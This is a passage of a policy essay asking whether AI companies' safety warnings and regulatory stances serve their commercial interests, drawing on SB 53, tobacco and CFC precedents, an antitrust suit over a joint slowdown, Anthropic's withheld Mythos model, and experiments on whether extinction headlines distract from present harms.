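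A law like SB 53 gives the leading companies little protection from competition. In the example, the giant gains if its price rises by more than 0.02%. But a fixed cost doesn't make it more expensive to serve one more customer, so prices rise only if some companies leave the market or never enter it. The giant's main competitors are other giants, which pay the same tiny share, and start-ups, which pay nothing, so only companies in between are at a noticeable disadvantage. Licensing could protect the leaders much more, because a regulator that can refuse a licence can keep newcomers out altogether, as the airline regulator did.

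### Open models

A law that applies only to the largest AI companies can still hurt the start-ups it exempts. Critics of SB 1047 feared that liability would lead Meta to stop releasing open models. If that happened, start-ups that build on those models would have to pay a company like OpenAI or Anthropic to use one of its models.

This would also come closer to meeting Salop and Scheffman's condition than the fixed cost in the example. Free models limit how much developers can charge for closed ones. If fewer free models appeared, the price of closed models could rise by much more than their developers spent on compliance, even if no start-up were driven out of business.

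The strength of this effect depends on the rule. OpenAI's August 2026 request to strengthen SB 53 concerned monitoring during training and testing, when every developer still controls its model, so the change would not single out open models. Duties that continue after release are much harder for developers of open models to meet. But Chinese companies now lead in open models, and California has little power over a developer with no business in the state. Start-ups could switch to Chinese models, which would limit any price increase and leave the state with less oversight of the models they use.

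### Cigarettes and the ozone layer

In 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power to regulate tobacco. Health campaigners supported the law, and so did Philip Morris, which made Marlboro and sold about half of the cigarettes in the United States. Its rivals R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard opposed the law, and critics called it the Marlboro Monopoly Act. The nickname was partly justified. The law restricted advertising, which a small brand needs more than Marlboro does. It also required new products to pass an FDA review while letting older ones stay on sale, and it barred the FDA from banning cigarettes altogether.

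In a 2005 study of Philip Morris's internal documents, Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone found that the company also hoped supporting regulation would repair its reputation and improve its position in lawsuits. An AI developer facing lawsuits over its chatbots could benefit in the same way from supporting a law that did not affect its competitors.

The tobacco law did the public some good, but it is hard to say how much. The share of American adults who smoked fell from about 21% in 2009 to under 12% in 2021, but smoking had already been declining for decades. The law banned most flavoured cigarettes but exempted menthol, by far the most popular flavour.

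The gain was much clearer with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Scientists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, spent years disputing the evidence and opposing limits. In 1978 the United States banned most CFC spray cans, and American producers began to worry about further rules that would not bind their foreign competitors.

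In 1986 DuPont supported international limits on CFCs, and governments agreed the Montreal Protocol the next year. In March 1988, days after a panel of scientists reported that the ozone layer was already thinning, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs. By then CFCs were cheap and earned thin profits. DuPont was developing substitutes that would cost several times as much, and few customers would have bought them while CFCs remained legal and plentiful. The treaty helped create a market for these substitutes. It also worked, and United Nations scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040. The companies' interests did affect the outcome, since some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which governments agreed in 2016 to cut back.

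DuPont behaved like an oil company until about 1986 and like Yandle's bootleggers afterwards, so both comparisons can fit the same company at different times. DuPont and Philip Morris both stood to profit from the rules they backed, but the treaty DuPont backed eliminated the dangerous product, while the tobacco law Philip Morris backed left cigarettes on sale. The fact that OpenAI would profit from a monitoring rule therefore gives a legislator very little evidence about whether the rule would prevent another attack like the one on Hugging Face.

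### How the developers' conduct fits the theory

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and in 2025 the industry lobbied to block state AI laws altogether. This contradicts the simple moat theory that the largest developers will welcome costly rules because they can afford them.

Salop and Scheffman's condition better explains the opposition to SB 1047, because the bill exempted nearly all small companies and so would have raised costs mainly for the leading ones. A company may oppose such a law and still want one that burdens its competitors.

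OpenAI's 2026 request fits the moat claim better. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, OpenAI reported that its new safeguards had taken "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Once a company has paid for such safeguards, it benefits from a law that makes its competitors pay too. The moat claim also assumes that small companies are less able to bear these costs, and OpenAI said so itself when it argued against state requirements in 2025: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

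But unless California lowered the $500 million threshold, the new duties would fall mainly on OpenAI's large rivals, which can also afford them. Darren Kimura's warning that the request could make it harder for newcomers to compete would hold only if the rules eventually covered smaller companies. For now, OpenAI would gain mostly from preventing Google and Anthropic from saving money by being less careful, and the public would gain too if the safeguards work.

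Many specialists worry more about weak rules than about rules that shield leading companies from competition. The 17 AI policy experts interviewed for a 2024 study of the United States mainly feared that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that put too much weight on some goals. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials think about, and 13 described advocacy such as lobbying. Ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine companies' control of information. Fewer thought that officials deferred to the companies' prestige or that the industry had captured the media.

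These are counts of what a few experts brought up, and they don't measure each method's influence. Still, the experts' fears are closer to the oil comparison than to the moat claim. The philosopher Thomas Metcalf raised the opposite concern in 2025, arguing that supporters of AI safety regulation need to take the risk of capture seriously.

A shortage of expertise can lead either to weak rules or to rules that protect the leading companies. Most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, so a new agency would probably hire from those companies and borrow their tests. If the companies persuade the agency that the tests are too immature to enforce, the rules will be weak. If the agency turns the companies' existing practices into law, a newcomer with a different but equally safe approach will have to change, while the leaders won't. Either outcome can occur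 without bribery or a deliberate plan. The 2024 study therefore recommends building technical expertise inside government and civil society, and providing funding that does not come from the industry.

### The lawsuit over a joint slowdown

Companies can also limit competition without any law, by agreeing to compete less. On 18 September 2026, six days after Dario Amodei called for AI development to slow down, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. Their central argument, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), is that customers get less for their money when rivals agree to progress more slowly than competition would force them to.

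The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies on section 1 of the Sherman Act, the federal law against agreements that restrain trade. The plaintiffs want triple damages and an order to stop the coordination. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint cites no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs argue instead that the companies made the agreement openly.

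| Date in 2026 | What the complaint relies on |
|---|---|
| July | Senior staff at several developers sign a statement about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" |
| 12 September | Amodei proposes a slowdown and says some safety talks would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Sam Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agree with his proposals |
| 14 September | Altman says OpenAI need not wait for an exemption or a law |
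| 15 September | Chris Lehane confirms that OpenAI has been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks |

The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they also accept that each company may slow down by itself. They do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption either. They had little choice on that point, because the Supreme Court ruled in the coal dispute in 1965 that companies may lobby the government together even if they intend to eliminate competition. A developer that lobbies for rules that protect it from competition is therefore usually acting legally, but one that makes a private pact with its rivals may not be, even if it is trying to prevent a disaster.

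Older cases help the plaintiffs somewhat. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers defend its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work. In 1969 the government sued US carmakers for agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and they settled. But the plaintiffs first have to prove that an agreement existed. Amodei's essay set no common speed or date, and endorsing an idea in public is not obviously an agreement to carry it out. They would also have to show what they lost, which may be difficult because Anthropic released a new model within two months.

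The companies did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked for comment. Amodei had earlier wanted the government to mediate safety talks "or at least enable" them with a waiver, while Altman thought the work could begin without one. No outlet appears to have reported a ruling by early December.

The companies' request for an antitrust exemption has mostly met with suspicion in Washington. Some senators had tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. But Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted that companies were sincere in asking for safety rules while seeking permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes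 the request as a broad exemption, although Amodei had written of a narrow one. On the left, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

The companies may not need an antitrust exemption for much of what they want to do. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) includes a debate over whether existing law is enough or regulators need to give clearer guidance.

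If four leading companies agreed to slow down and nobody else did, Meta and the Chinese developers would catch up, so "moat-digging" is a poor description of such a pact. It would protect the leaders only if governments imposed the same limits on everyone, which Amodei hopes his plan will lead to. The effect on competition would then depend heavily on the details of those limits. A ceiling on capability, for example, could freeze the current ranking.

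The companies' preference for acting together is weak evidence about whether they want safety rules in order to limit competition. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's share prospectus to mean that it will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. A cartel would take that position, but so would a company that was frightened of the risks and expected to lose its customers to a more reckless competitor. In November, Anthropic then delayed its next models by at least six weeks without waiting for the others, and a company interested only in a cartel would have had no reason to do that.

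Regulators could reduce the suspicion by distinguishing between the subjects companies discuss. Developers can share a test for dangerous behaviour, or warn one another about an escape, without giving customers a worse product. Talks about release dates and the pace of training are much closer to what antitrust law exists to prevent, and the case for having a government official present is strongest for those talks.

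## Whether warnings of catastrophe sell products or crowd out present harms

A warning could also benefit a company without leading to any rule, by advertising its product or by distracting people from present harms. The claim that warnings work as advertising is true only if investors, customers and recruits respond to them. The claim that warnings distract from present harms depends on what the public and legislators do.

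### The model Anthropic held back

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and declined to sell it to the general public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says this was because AI could now beat all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company wrote that Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

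Anthropic expected attackers to have similar tools before long, so it gave defenders a head start. Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase were among the launch partners, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use.

Some readers immediately suspected marketing. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes one who complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model and thought Anthropic was "planting seeds in the hype garden". Others took the decision at face value, including the software developer Simon Willison, who titled his post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

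On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus treats the release as proof that the alarm had been overdone. He notes that the world had not ended and that a model considered too dangerous in April was available in June to anyone who could pay.

The reversal is less damning than it looks, because Anthropic had said in April that it wanted to release such models widely once it had safeguards that blocked their most dangerous outputs. But the restriction wasn't purely a sacrifice, because Anthropic also announced in April what partners would pay when their free use ran out. It was introducing its most expensive model to some of the world's largest companies while warning about the model.

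### What outside tests found

Anthropic had claimed a large improvement in Mythos's ability to find security flaws and to exploit them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence for each claim.

Epoch combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index of how well models exploit software flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had said the two models were equally good, based on tests of an earlier version of Mythos or on tests so easy that both models scored close to the maximum.

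The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. By June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000. But they had also begun searching much harder, partly at Anthropic's expense, and a company that searches more will find more even with an older tool. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited software, had reportedly used other AI scanners before they tried Mythos, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos was mainly better at avoiding false alarms and judging which flaws mattered.

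The British government's AI Security Institute also found, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, that the model was more capable than earlier ones, particularly in attacks with many stages. Quinn, a technology journalist, stressed that those tests could not establish whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

Anthropic therefore didn't invent the danger, though it may have overstated how much better Mythos was at finding flaws. A warning can also help sell a product even when it is accurate.

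### Did the warning raise money?

Marcus points out that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply after the announcement. In February investors had valued the company at $350 billion, not counting the $30 billion they were putting in. On 15 April, eight days after the announcement, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Draws Investor Offers at Over $800 Billion Value* (2026) reported offers at more than double that valuation. Six weeks later the company raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion (Nolan, *Anthropic raises $65 billion at record $965 billion valuation*, 2026).

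Sales rose as fast as the valuation. Anthropic put its annualised revenue at $14 billion in February, and The Next Web's *Anthropic attracts $800 billion valuation offers* (2026) puts it at $30 billion by early April. The February valuation of $380 billion, including the new investment, and the April offers of $800 billion were both about 27 times revenue. Growth in sales is therefore enough to explain the jump in valuation.

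The calculation can't rule out some effect from Mythos, because investors usually pay a lower multiple as a company gets bigger and its growth slows. But even if Mythos attracted money, the warning may not have been the reason. An investor who heard that a model could break into every major browser learned how capable it was, whether the news came as a warning or a boast. Nobody has compared two similar models, one announced with a warning and one without.

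The broader version of the claim is that talk of extinction has increased investment across the industry. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) collects arguments for this, including one that such talk makes AI seem powerful enough for countries to compete over. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reply that no evidence supports the claim. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion in 2023, but they argue that ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the worry about extinction. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, but readers can assess their point about ChatGPT without trusting them.

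Research on share prices offers little evidence for or against the hype claim. In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) sorted 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles by the kind of AI risk they discussed and tested whether shares that tend to move with each kind of news earn different returns. Only news about misinformation had a reliable effect, and its peaks mostly coincided with news about AI laws. News about malicious use had no reliable effect, and Shen couldn't derive a testable measure of news about system failures. The study doesn't separate warnings by AI developers from other news, so it can't settle the claim.

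*Hedging the Singularity* (2026) presents a theoretical model of why AI shares are expensive. In the model, people buy the shares partly as insurance against AI taking over their work, since the shares should do well if that happens. The risk of extinction lowers the price, because AI is most likely to kill shareholders in the same futures in which it makes them richest. If this is right, a company trying to raise money should promise that AI will transform the economy and avoid mentioning the risk of extinction.

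### Customers, recruits and the public

No published study appears to have tested whether a developer's warnings win it customers or staff. The American Marketing Association's *Think Twice Before Marketing AI as "Better than Humans"* summarises the closest research on customers, four experiments in which companies presented AI as superior to people. These claims made consumers see AI as a threat to humanity and rate the brand lower, especially if they were already anxious about AI.

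Awe may sell AI products better than fear does. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people who know less about AI are typically more open to using it because it seems magical to them. Differences in how much people feared AI's impact on humanity did not explain the result, so the research gives no reason to think that fear itself sells products, though a frightening story could add to the sense of magic.

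The only evidence on whether warnings of catastrophe help companies recruit is what executives and staff say. Dario Amodei claims that people join Anthropic because of its safety practices, but those are precautions rather than alarming predictions. Jacob Coxon saw the danger as a reason to leave.

If the warnings are meant to make the public like AI, they are failing. An AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026 found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Our World in Data compared five surveys in November, and in each one more Americans were negative than positive about AI. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A 32-country Ipsos survey found more excitement about AI in Asia and Latin America than in Europe and North America.

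These polls don't show that the warnings caused the hostility, which also reflects worries about jobs and data centres. They also don't completely refute the hype claim, because a bank can buy a coding tool even if its customers dislike AI, and Anthropic's revenue grew enormously while the public viewed AI unfavourably. But public fear also makes voters want to restrict AI, which few companies would want from their advertising. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, a study of Americans and Dutch people, found that those who had become more aware of the danger widely endorsed a government role in regulating AI.

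### What headlines about extinction do to readers

The distraction claim, unlike the hype claim, has been tested directly by experiment. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total and hypotheses registered in advance. Each person in the main groups read five news headlines with short introductions on one of three topics, AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the writing would not differ between groups.

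The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. The table shows the effect of the existential-risk headlines on these ratings. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

| What people rated | February 2024 (3,000 in the US) | May 2024 (3,000 in the US and UK) | June 2024 (4,800 in the US) |
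|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Reading headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing it, but did not consistently make them less worried about present harms. In the first experiment, it made them slightly more worried about them. People considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

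The figure of −0.42 is the only result that favours the distraction claim. Before the correction, chance alone would have produced a difference that large less than 1% of the time. After it, the probability was 5.1%, just above the usual 5% limit. A result that close deserves some weight, but the effect did not reappear in the larger June experiment. The two estimates average to a tiny fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale.

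Warnings of extinction may be a poor way to get people's attention, and so a poor way for a company to distract voters. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme, while jobs and children were the strongest. Some of the researchers work for organisations that try to mobilise the public on AI, so they had a practical reason to find out which messages work.

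### Why the experiments can't settle what legislators do

Warnings of catastrophe could change what legislators work on without changing public opinion. Survey participants can rate two dangers at eight out of ten, but a parliamentary committee has a fixed number of hours, and its members' staff have to decide which experts to invite and which clauses to draft. Legislators also hear the same warnings for months, often from executives they meet in person, whereas participants in the experiments read five headlines and then answered a questionnaire. The experiments date from early 2024, before most of the events that have made catastrophe seem more immediate.

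The public record from 2023, when talk of extinction first became prominent, is mixed on whether such warnings crowd out present harms. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and only one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies were already handling those issues. But President Biden's executive order on AI, issued days earlier, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risk. Funding for work on present harms also continued. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021.

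California has since acted on both kinds of harm. In the weeks before Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he signed 17 other bills on generative AI, on subjects such as deepfakes. The next year he signed SB 53 and, two weeks later, a law on companion chatbots. Lawmakers might have done even more about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction. But if the warnings crowded out other subjects, one would expect to see it in California, and these laws suggest that it didn't happen there.

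### What weakened Europe's AI rules

Kayser-Bril's main example is the European Union's AI Act. He says Ursula von der Leyen pushed to weaken it within months of repeating the industry's warning about extinction. But the arguments that European governments and the Commission made at the time, and in later attempts to weaken AI rules, were not about extinction.

| Date | Protection at stake | Main argument for weakening it |
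|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | France, Germany and Italy oppose binding rules for the models behind systems like ChatGPT, and propose codes of conduct | Strict rules would hurt innovation and European companies |
| December 2023 | Negotiators turn the Parliament's full ban on live facial recognition in public into a ban with exceptions | Police need it for serious crimes |
| February 2025 | The Commission plans to withdraw a directive that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI | Governments and Parliament were unlikely to agree on it |
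| November 2025 | The Commission proposes delaying the rules on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit by up to 16 months | Red tape, and technical standards that were not ready |

France had a commercial reason for its position in 2023, because it hoped the start-up Mistral would become a European rival to OpenAI. Germany had similar hopes for Aleph Alpha. OpenAI had made a narrower argument in 2022, when it told officials that its general-purpose model was not high-risk. The claim that regulation stifles innovation was the most common excuse for capture in the news reports that Abeba Birhane's team studied.

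Fear of catastrophe probably made the EU's AI Act stricter. The Commission's 2021 draft had no special duties for general-purpose models. The final law does, and it also requires developers to test for dangers and report serious incidents if a model poses "systemic risk". The law presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. ChatGPT's release may explain much of this change, but warnings about powerful models gave lawmakers little reason to leave these duties out.

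The delay proposed in November 2025 supports Kayser-Bril's argument better than anything that happened in 2023. It would postpone protections against discrimination in hiring and lending, while the duties for general-purpose models had applied since August. Judged only by its outcome, the proposal would delay action on present harms but not on distant ones.

But the timing doesn't fit the idea that warnings of extinction were a distraction, because governments were by then talking about extinction less. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* describes how policymakers moved away from the subject at the Paris summit in February 2025, after it had been prominent at the two previous summits. If the warnings were protecting companies from rules on present harms, that protection should have weakened as governments paid less attention to them. Instead, pressure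 against those rules grew. In July, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mercedes-Benz, complained of unclear and overlapping rules and asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties, including those for general-purpose models. A manufacturer that uses AI to screen job applicants has reasons to want those rules delayed that don't depend on its views about superintelligence.

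### The opposite accusation

Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, made the opposite accusation in May 2024, telling *The Guardian* during the AI summit in Seoul that technology companies had diverted the world's attention from existential risk. The first summit had concentrated on the most serious dangers, but the Seoul agenda also covered subjects such as privacy and jobs. Tegmark blamed industry lobbying and compared the delay in regulating AI with the decades between the first evidence that smoking causes cancer and serious regulation of tobacco.

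Tegmark was right about where the summits were heading, as Paris showed, but his explanation is no better documented than Kayser-Bril's. Sixteen companies promised in Seoul to manage severe risks, which would be odd if companies were campaigning to change the subject. The experiments suggest that voters cared more about jobs than extinction, so officials could have widened the agenda for that reason. The best evidence for Tegmark's explanation is Garrison Lovely's finding that most leaders of the largest technology companies dismissed the danger or avoided the subject, along with Mark Zuckerberg's attempt to quieten Elon Musk in 2014.

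Tegmark and Kayser-Bril could each be right about some companies, since OpenAI and Anthropic have talked about extinction far more than Meta or Nvidia, but they can't both be right about the overall effect on governments. In 2025, both of their causes lost ground to the promise of economic growth. At the Paris summit, Vice-President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. That same week, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the directive on suing over harm from AI.
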